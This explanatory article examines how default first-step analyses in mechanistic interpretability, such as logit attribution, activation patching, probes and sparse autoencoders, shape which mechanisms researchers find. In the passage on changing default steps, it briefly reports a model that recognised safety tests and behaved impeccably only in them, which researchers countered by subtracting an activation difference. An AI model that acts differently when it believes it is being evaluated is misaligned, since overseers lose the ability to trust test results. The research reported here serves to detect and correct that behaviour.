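# How default first-step analyses steer which mechanisms interpretability researchers find

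## What interpretability researchers do first

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks work on the inside. Training sets a network's millions or billions of internal numbers, but nobody writes down what those numbers compute. Researchers try to work out the mechanism of a behaviour, meaning the internal computation that produces it. Many describe the mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say carries out the behaviour. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because researchers hope that knowing a model's inner workings will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it unclear whether current methods can do this.

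Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour may choose their first analysis to suit the case, or they may use a default because it is customary, a tutorial taught it, or their software includes it. Settings within an analysis, such as the test sentences or the method of scoring answers, can also be defaults. These defaults may narrow the explanations researchers consider and, ultimately, the mechanisms they find.

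### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early language model that researchers often practice on, uses vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through 12 layers.

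Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small and 144 in all. A head computes how much to draw on each earlier position, and separately it computes what to copy from there. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes the vector at each position on its own. Both blocks add their output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If one leaves out a normalisation step, the effect of a layer is simply

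stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additive structure is critical for interpretability. The final vector at a position is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the components added there, so a researcher can separate the sum into these parts.

The model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the results. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the difference is 3.5, the first token is about 33 times as probable as the second.

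### The basic tools

Direct logit attribution splits the score of an output token into the amounts that each component adds to it directly. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the token, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the vectors that the components added. If one holds the normalisation scale fixed, then

logit = u·c₁ + u·c₂ + u·c₃ + …

and each term belongs to one component. A large positive term marks a component that pushes towards the token, a negative term one that pushes against it. Indirect effects do not appear. A head in layer 3 may supply information that a head in layer 9 cannot do without, and its own term may still be close to zero. A related method, the logit lens, applies the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the later layers did not exist, and so gives a rough picture of the answer taking shape.

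Activation patching measures causal effects. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, which produces the right answer, and on a corrupted prompt, which does not. Then the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites one internal activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the answer recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the value of the researcher's chosen metric. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Patching detects indirect effects as well as direct ones, but it can only find parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

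An attention-pattern plot shows how much a head draws on each earlier position. Such plots are quick to make and easy to read, but they may also be easy to over-read, because they show where a head takes information from, not what that information is. By the later layers, for example, the vector at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence, so a head that attends to the full stop may be copying that summary rather than information about punctuation.

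A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations, such as a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. The network may not use that information, however, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from its presence alone.

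Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty: networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by storing them along overlapping directions, so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active and try to label it. The tool measures which learned directions are active, so what it can show depends on what the autoencoder has learned.

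### The indirect object example

TransformerLens, a software library for studying GPT-2-style models, comes with a notebook of runnable code called *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which teaches newcomers how several of these tools fit together. Its author explains each step while working through one behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 Small favours "Mary" over "John". *Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper from Redwood Research, had already traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Roughly, this circuit identifies the names, detects which one occurs twice, and predicts the other. The notebook tries to recover that result quickly, with deliberately less rigour than the paper.

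The author starts with the data and the metric, writing four sentence templates and filling in each one twice so that each name in a pair is the right answer once and the wrong answer once. All eight prompts have the same number of tokens and every name is a single token, so positions align across prompts. The metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name. It ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across the eight prompts and averages 3.552, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The last step of GPT-2 Small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit whatever the sentence, and the pairing cancels this bias.

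Besides a bias towards common names, the logit difference also controls for how the model decides whether a person should come next at all, and whether to refer to that person by name, with a pronoun, or with a phrase that starts with an article. The TransformerLens notebook counts this as an advantage because it isolates the ability under study. On the notebook's test sentence about a bottle of milk, "Mary" gets 70.1% of the probability and "John" 4.5%. The articles and pronouns among the ten most likely tokens ("the", "them", "his", "her", "a", "their" and "him") get 14.6% between them, more than three times John's share. A component that raised both names equally at the expense of these words could matter a good deal for the model's output, but its contribution to the logit difference would be zero. The metric is a sensible choice for someone who only wants to know how the model tells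 the two names apart, but it partly determines which mechanisms a researcher can find before the search begins.

The author next suggests an optional step, which is to reason about how a transformer could do the task before running experiments, and writes down two candidates. In the first, the model brings both names to the final position and an MLP deletes the repeated one. In the second, a head that looks for names receives a signal that keeps it from attending to the repeated one. The first candidate looks better if MLPs contribute most of the direct effect on the logits, and the second looks better if attention heads do.

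The author advises beginning the actual analysis "at the end", with the output, and working backwards, on the grounds that training optimises the output and so a researcher can always interpret it directly. The logit lens shows that GPT-2 Small cannot tell the names apart until layer 7, and that almost all of the improvement comes from layer 9's attention block. Direct logit attribution then narrows 144 heads to a handful. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer first, then head) push strongly towards the right name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 push against it, which the author finds surprising and does not explain. The notebook plots attention patterns for the three highest-scoring heads on either side, on the first prompt only, and both kinds attend to the indirect object. The opening analysis is therefore already steering the work, because its scores determine which six heads the researcher looks at.

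The author acknowledges that all of this covers only the last stage of the circuit, and turns to activation patching. The corrupted version of each prompt repeats the other name, which flips the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position shows that the relevant information is at the second mention of the repeated name in the early layers and moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8. Patching single heads then identifies two groups that direct logit attribution had not singled out: early heads that detect the repetition, and middle heads that move that information to the end of the sentence. Patching also marks the first MLP as important. The author sets that result aside as a general fact about GPT-2 Small that isn't specific to this task, but admits that the evidence for this is only suggestive.

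Patching therefore recovers much of what the opening analysis left out, but not the components that choose between a name, a pronoun and an article. Both the clean and corrupted prompts call for a name, so these components behave alike in both runs and patching doesn't detect them. Since both tools miss these components, their agreement is less independent than it can look. The author is aware of this and advises trying several kinds of corrupted prompt and working out beforehand what each can reveal.

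The comparison with Redwood's circuit revealed a group of heads that the notebook's analysis had missed, the backup name movers, which do little in normal operation but compensate when one of the main heads fails. By direct logit attribution, head 9.9 contributes 2.99 to the logit difference, so switching it off at the final position should reduce the difference from 3.55 to about 0.57, but it falls only to 2.92. Head 10.7 now lowers the difference much less, and head 10.10, one of the backups, raises it more. The author looked for this effect because the published paper had described it, and nothing in the earlier plots had given a reason to look.

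This also limits the notebook as evidence. Its author already knew the answer, says so, and picked a behaviour on which the standard tools were known to do well. The notebook shows what an expert thinks a beginner should learn, and gives an example of a default routine that works on most of a circuit but fails on a specific part. It cannot show how the same routine performs on a behaviour that nobody has explained yet.

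### Other ways to start

Some practitioners start with activation patching instead of at the output. They patch the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the information travels, then patch individual heads, and look at attention patterns last. A typical exercise uses a text that gives a person's full name and later repeats the first name, so that the model should predict the surname next. Swapping the surname in the corrupted prompt traces a different path through the network than swapping the first name does. The order of work differs from that of researchers who start at the output, but the tools and the metric, again the logit difference, are mostly the same.

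Others start with visualisations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which includes a roadmap for beginners, lists visualisation as one way to generate a first hypothesis. A researcher might plot attention patterns to understand a head, or highlight the words in a text that activate a neuron. The review warns that researchers can easily overgeneralise from such plots and that any claim based on them needs further experiments.

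The methods researchers use first have changed over time and differ between communities. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount that around 2020 the dominant method in computer vision was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classification. The term "mechanistic interpretability" arose there to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were increasingly distrusted. Language model researchers had been using probes, attention maps, the geometry of word vectors and the analysis of single neurons since at least 2016. Vision researchers then began studying language models without much contact with this group and, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, have often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates. Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability tend to begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. Students who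 follow them learn a set of tools without learning the earlier arguments over similar tools, and that may matter more than which tool comes first.

The default first steps are still changing. Newcomers now learn activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders as core techniques, with direct logit attribution as a useful extra. Interest in much simpler methods has also grown. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic, whose Sonnet model had begun to recognise safety tests and behave impeccably in them. According to the paper, Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that present a real user, and subtracted it. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could go back to testing it without having to find a circuit. If this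 style of work spreads, taking a difference of averages may become the next default first step.

### Why defaults exist, and what teachers warn against

Teachers of interpretability commonly divide a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and writing up. Exploration can take more than half of the time. They advise exploring without a fixed plan, gaining as much information per hour as possible, ideally with a new plot every few minutes, and changing approach after a couple of hours of learning nothing. Trying hard to refute one's favourite explanation comes later, in the testing stage. This advice is reasonable in a field where an experiment may take seconds, but it probably also makes researchers rely more on defaults, since someone who wants a plot every few minutes will mostly make the plots that the library already provides.

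The TransformerLens notebook warns against two traps. One is confusion, in which a researcher with no hypothesis piles up data and makes no progress. The other is dogmatism, which includes "flinching away from running the experiments that might disconfirm" a favoured idea. The warning about confusion is in effect an argument for having some routine. A beginner who faces 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 15 token positions needs a starting point, and an analysis that singles out five or six heads within minutes gives the next experiment a target. The warning about dogmatism concerns researchers who hold on to a hypothesis despite evidence against it, so it does not cover someone who promptly drops every refuted idea but only ever thinks of ideas that the first plot suggests.

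Shared routines also make results comparable and tools reusable. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several circuit studies had followed the same steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads and MLPs or into single neurons. Then they patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour does not need, typically working back from the output towards the input. Because the steps were so regular, the team could automate the last one with a program called ACDC. On a task where GPT-2 Small continues a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

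ACDC saves researchers substantial labour, which was possible because they already shared a common workflow. It also builds in their habit of starting at the output, so anyone who runs it starts there whether or not they have thought about it. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five circuits. For three of them, the reference answer came from people who had used much the same workflow, so agreement partly measures how well ACDC reproduces that workflow. The other two came from tiny networks compiled from known programs, where the right answer does not depend on anyone's analysis.

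### What published papers can tell

Tutorials show what teachers recommend, but not how often researchers follow that advice. Published papers are poor evidence of how often they do, because papers present the analyses that support their conclusions and seldom the order in which researchers ran them.

The closest thing to a count is a 233-entry summary table by Zhang and colleagues, who tagged each paper in their survey with the main method it used to locate the relevant part of a network. In their categories, causal attribution covers interventions such as activation patching, and vocabulary projection covers methods like the logit lens. Magnitude analysis, which picks out components by the size of their activations or similar scores, has by far the most entries in the full list. But about half of those entries come from work on efficient training and inference, where researchers often want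 to know which parts of a model they can compress or skip. The right-hand column excludes that work.

| Main locating method | All entries (233) | Without efficiency work (168) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | 104 | 53 |
| Causal attribution | 58 | 57 |
| Probing | 27 | 25 |
| Gradient methods | 16 | 12 |
| Vocabulary projection | 13 | 12 |
| Circuit discovery | 12 | 6 |
| None given | 3 | 3 |

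These figures show no single tool dominating the study of behaviour, though two families of method account for about two thirds of the entries in the right-hand column. The table records each paper's primary method, which need not be the first one the researchers tried. A team may start with the logit lens, use it to choose a layer, and then publish a patching study that mentions the logit lens only briefly. Zhang and colleagues also used search keywords that included "neuron", "circuit" and "sparse autoencoder", which made their search more likely to find papers using some methods than others. Their comments on interventions are more directly relevant to defaults. They note that researchers often rely on a single locating method when intervening on models, and that only some studies combine several to check whether they identify the same components.

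Other counts measure related things. For *From Insights to Actions* (2024), researchers named papers that had influenced their work; over a third of these analysed representations and 24% involved probing. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, audits ten papers, three on sparse autoencoders and two on probing, but this sample is too small to show how common each method is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) covers 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal and examines what role they give to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Twenty of them (7.2%) use that text as the means of interpretation, and another 81 (29.3%) use it as one component of their method. Some researchers may therefore start by reading what the model wrote, without examining its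 activations.

Asking researchers directly would be better than any of this. Northeastern University's *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invites people who use mechanistic interpretability to an interview about their projects, how they use the techniques, and what difficulties they run into. Such interviews could establish what people run first and why, if the interviewers ask about it.

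### Three claims about defaults

People who worry about default analyses may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The weakest claim is that defaults affect results, meaning that the researcher would have reported a different circuit with another metric or corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since the circuit-finding methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted data. On the two tiny networks with known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. Rerunning the IOI analysis under many settings tests the claim on a larger scale.

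A stronger claim is that defaults narrow the hypotheses researchers consider. The researcher may now be an AI agent with the same toolkit, like the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Results that change with the method do not establish this claim, because a circuit can gain or lose a few heads with every change of metric while the researcher considers the same explanations. A proper test would give the same network to analysts who start in different ways and record which explanations they consider. The IOI notebook contains hints for and against the claim. Its first attention plots cover only the heads that direct logit attribution ranked highest. But its author wrote down two rival mechanisms before running the first experiment, and later also plotted the heads that patching ranked highest.

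The strongest claim is that default analyses make the whole field miss mechanisms. A single analysis that misses something doesn't show this. The notebook's routine missed the backup heads in the IOI circuit, but Redwood's researchers had already found them and described them in the same paper as the rest of the circuit. For the field to miss a mechanism, the teams studying a behaviour would all have to overlook it, and later tests would have to fail to reveal it. Demonstrating this requires either a network whose true mechanism is known independently or a team that started with a different analysis and found what the usual ones had missed.

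## What each opening analysis can and cannot detect

Each basic interpretability tool returns results in a fixed form. Direct logit attribution gives one number per component, and a linear probe gives one direction in the activations. A mechanism that does not fit the form may not show up in the results, or it may produce a clear result that misdescribes it. Researchers can recognise these failures only when they already know the mechanism, so most of the evidence comes from tiny networks, artificial tasks and, in one case, a computer chip.

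Before running any tool, the researcher also has to choose what to examine. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) compares the options, which include whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that cut across many neurons. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, far too many to test one by one, and the number of directions is unlimited. Researchers therefore train a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions, then study those. Mueller and colleagues observe that the units in current use are mostly linear, meaning that a property corresponds to a weighted sum of neuron activations, and recommend searching for units that can capture more complicated structure.

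### The exclusive-or of two bits

The exclusive-or of two bits is the smallest case in which linear tools fail. It is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or | Product of the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the two bits are a network's activations, and a researcher looks for the answer by taking a difference of means. The two inputs with answer 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1), have an average of (0.5, 0.5). The two inputs with answer 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same average. The difference is zero, although the two bits determine the answer completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that a comparison of means can miss any property that changes the spread or shape of the activations but not their average.

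*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations, proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if all classes have the same mean activation, and that some linear probe can in every other case. The first part holds because probes are usually trained to minimise a convex loss, or measure of error. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes share one mean, the probe's loss is therefore at least as large as the loss from giving that same prediction for every input.

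"Beat" refers here to loss, not accuracy. The rule "answer 1 if the bits sum to more than 0.5" is linear and gets three of the four inputs right. But normal training will not find this rule. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear probe that minimises the usual logistic loss gives every input the same score when the means are equal. A researcher would read that as chance performance and might conclude that the information is absent.

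The failure depends on which layer the researcher examines. If a layer also computed the product of the two bits, the class means would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for answer 0 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for answer 1. The difference of means would then be nonzero, showing that the layer holds some information about the answer. But it would point along the product alone, which is 0 for (0, 0) as well as for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it would not separate the two classes. A linear probe could separate them perfectly, because the exclusive-or equals the first bit plus the second bit minus twice the product. A network whose output depends on an exclusive-or must represent it in a linearly readable form by the last layer, since the final step to the logits is linear, so a researcher who finds nothing in an early layer may find the answer in a later one.

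*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an earlier observation that the exclusive-or of two features is commonly readable along a single direction inside trained models, perhaps more often than the models need. The two-bit example therefore probably overstates how often linear tools fail in practice. But these extra directions can mislead a probe. If a researcher trains a probe for one feature using only inputs that lack a second feature, the first feature and the exclusive-or of the two agree on every training example. The probe could learn the exclusive-or instead, and it would then fail on inputs that have the second feature. In the paper's small network, the exclusive-or needs much larger weights. Researchers usually penalise large weights in training, so the probe would probably learn the simpler feature.

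More flexible probes can detect information that linear probes miss. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, and warns that a failed linear probe does not show that the structure is absent. The choice of probe can also change how researchers describe a network. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one team used nonlinear probes to read the board from a network trained on the board game Othello, and later work succeeded with linear probes. However, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself. In the two-bit example, a small neural network used as a probe would get every answer right, but this would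 show only that the bits were available.

Activation patching can show that an input bit matters without showing which function the network computes. If the clean input is (0, 1), with answer 1, and the corrupted input is (1, 1), with answer 0, restoring the first bit fully recovers the answer. But a network that computes "second bit and not first" would give the same result. If the corrupted input is (1, 0) instead, the clean and corrupted answers are both 1, so there is nothing to recover.

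### Strong and weak features

Probes and differences of means need labelled examples, so a researcher must already suspect that a property matters before using them. Other opening analyses, such as principal component analysis (PCA), need no labels. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and researchers often plot the first two for an overview. This plot is a good guide to the mechanism only if the features most important to it are also the ones that vary most.

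In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two features of a 32-bit input, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

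On a PCA plot, the activations form two clean clusters that correspond entirely to the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot might think that the network does something very simple. When the team kept only the first two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later components.

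Unlike the exclusive-or in the raw bits, the hard feature was detectable in this layer. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activation patterns with and without the feature. By adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference, they could flip the network's answer on the hard feature for every input. The answers on the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. A difference of means would therefore have detected the hard feature for anyone who thought to test it. A researcher might run PCA to find out what to test, but the first two components showed no sign of this feature.

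Comparisons between networks had the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

The researchers identified two causes. The first is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier end up more strongly represented. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second cause seems to be that a network can build a nonlinear function in several ways, which spreads its signal over more dimensions. When the researchers counted every pattern in the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. Rare features were also weaker than common ones, and in transformers, features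 reported later in the output were generally weaker than those reported earlier.

Some image networks were exceptions and represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. One combination of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours the same kind of feature. The bias may also do less harm in realistic networks than in these experiments, where the team deliberately made both features equally important. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on ordinary photographs in which simpler features tended to matter more for the network's decisions, although complex ones also contributed.

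Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect" in which a whole field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Their experiments show how this could happen, but cannot show that it has happened in interpretability. The team expects sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because their training minimises squared reconstruction error. In the two-feature network, leaving out the easy feature would add about ten times as much error as leaving out the hard one, so an autoencoder with few directions would probably use them for the easy feature.

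The design of the autoencoder also matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every design assumes a geometry of concepts and recovers the concepts that fit it. An autoencoder scores each learned direction, then applies a rule that makes some directions active. In the common ReLU design, a direction is active when its score is above zero. All activations that meet this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a single direction can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. The TopK design activates the k directions with the highest scores. Its boundaries are more flexible, but it uses the same number of directions for every input, whether the concept needs two dimensions or fifty. The paper also introduces SpaDE, a design that compares each activation with a set of learned reference points.

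| Design | When a direction or reference point is active | Concepts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its score is above zero | Separable by a flat boundary; may need different numbers of dimensions |
| JumpReLU | Its score is above a threshold | Separable by a flat boundary; may need different numbers of dimensions |
| TopK | Its score is among the k highest | Separable by angle; all need the same number of dimensions |
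| SpaDE | It is close to the activation compared with the others | Separable by distance; may need different numbers of dimensions |

To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues created clusters of points to represent concepts. In one experiment, the clusters lay at different distances from the origin, so a flat boundary could separate the outer ones but not the inner ones. The team scored how well single directions matched a cluster, with 1 meaning that a direction was active on the whole cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

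The team designed SpaDE to handle the two properties these experiments vary, so its success there is not surprising. Results on a real image model, DINOv2, are better evidence. SpaDE had the most selective units for all ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps. But it also makes assumptions, and it can split a concept too finely. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. One design's failure to find a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

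A tool may also recover a concept in pieces. In the exclusive-or example, one ReLU direction can isolate (1, 0) and another can isolate (0, 1), but no single direction can isolate the two together. A researcher reading the list of directions would see two separate features and have to notice that they form one concept.

### Clear results that mislead

Direct logit attribution can give a large score to a component that has almost no effect. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, numbered from 0. Head 0.2 adds a vector to the residual stream. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 then read this vector and write roughly its negative, which erases about 90.7% of it. If c is the vector and u is the direction of an output token, the two contributions to the token's logit are

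u·c − 0.907 u·c = 0.093 u·c

Direct logit attribution assigns the first term to head 0.2 and the second to the six later heads. The sum is correct, but neither term alone is a good measure of its component's effect on the answer. The researchers confirmed that the later heads were responding to head 0.2. When they removed head 0.2's output from what those heads copy, 91% of the vector remained in the residual stream after layer 2's attention block, compared with 12% normally.

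The researchers then wrote four prompts to expose the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head 300 different samples of unrelated text instead, its score did not change, so the head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the sentence is about. The same treatment strongly affected four other high-scoring heads, as expected of heads that use the sentence.

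This example involves one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts because they expected the method to fail on them. They advise averaging over prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching. The TransformerLens notebook on indirect objects does both, and its paired prompts would cancel a constant push towards one name. Direct logit attribution on a single prompt would not cancel that push.

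Experiments that intervene can mislead too. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual analyses of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, and a simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as interpretability researchers switch off attention heads. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and the games happen to use different ones. Someone who saw only the results of disabling them could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey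 Kong.

The other analyses also found both real patterns and wrong leads. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel shown, but the five that the paper presents have no direct role in setting that brightness. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence others found some true connections but also linked two independent parts of the decoder. Summarising the activity of all transistors in a few signals revealed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that none of these results came close to the description of registers, adders and logic gates that an engineering student learns.

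A microprocessor is not a trained network, and "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" expresses scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. It also attributes its results partly to the task, and suggests that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip could have been made to repeat a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this by using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. The study is still a warning that an analysis describes a system in the terms it is given. Its analyses described the chip in terms of games and pixels because the researchers supplied those variables, and interpretability researchers likewise supply the behaviour, the prompts and the labels.

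### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The examples so far had a clear right answer, but in other cases several explanations may meet the usual criteria equally well, which researchers call non-identifiability. To study this problem, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or. They then searched exhaustively for explanations, which was possible only because the network is so small.

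The first of the team's two strategies was to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Of all the possible circuits, 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each of these, the team looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate that matched the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for neurons that carry out its steps. One candidate computed "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1", then checked whether both were true. The other computed "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", then checked whether either was true. To test a match, the researchers replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They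 found perfect matches for both candidates, 159 in total.

This second result matters more for opening analyses than the very large count does. A researcher who began with either algorithm would have found it in the network and seen it pass a strict causal test. They would have had no reason to try the other. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. They counted 56 exclusive-or formulas that a network of depth three could implement, and tried two in this example.

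Some of the extra explanations are probably harmless. A working circuit may still work after a connection that does very little is added, and the larger circuit then counts as a second explanation. But the conflict between the two algorithms is real, because their intermediate steps differ. The team also ignored relabellings that only swap 0 and 1, and left out explanations in which several neurons together represent one gate, so the count is too low in that respect.

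Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results don't establish that language models have the same problem to the same degree. But teams have already disagreed about small networks trained on group multiplication, and when Mahale (2026) varied the settings in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the circuits he obtained for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small barely overlapped.

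For some purposes, such as steering a model's output, people may not need a single right explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict and control the network. Such an explanation is less reassuring when the question is whether a model would behave well in a new situation, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can differ on others. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

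Later testing might correct a poor first analysis. To measure faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, researchers replace all signals from outside the circuit and compare the output with the full network's. The replacements may be activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this score identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They called a circuit better if it gave the same answer as the full model more often on 100 new prompts or, for one task, gave a correct answer more often.

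The circuits came from four automated search methods, including ACDC, applied to four behaviours of pretrained language models. With replacements from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Random guessing would get roughly half of the pairs wrong, so the score does carry information. The mistakes were mostly small, and lowered performance on the new prompts by an average of one or two percentage points. With zeros, the error rate rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%, not much better than chance. Conmy and colleagues had found that zeros worked best on their two tiny networks with known programs, so a setting that does well in a test with a known answer may do badly elsewhere.

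Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the replacements. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals. To check this, the team took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 pairs. The team could try up to 50 restorations per pair, but a restoration counted only if it also worked on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough.

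As the authors acknowledge, a circuit can give the same answers as the full model without using the same mechanism. The study therefore shows only that faithfulness scores can misjudge behaviour, which is easier to measure than mechanism. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that later testing will correct for a narrow start. If an opening analysis leads a team to the worse of two circuits, the faithfulness score may not reveal the mistake.

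### When combining tools helps

Each tool has known limits, but researchers can use several. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) traces this idea, known as triangulation, from social science in 1970 to epidemiology in 2016, where the recommendation was to apply methods with different assumptions to the same question. Methods that would fail for different reasons are unlikely to fail in the same way, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

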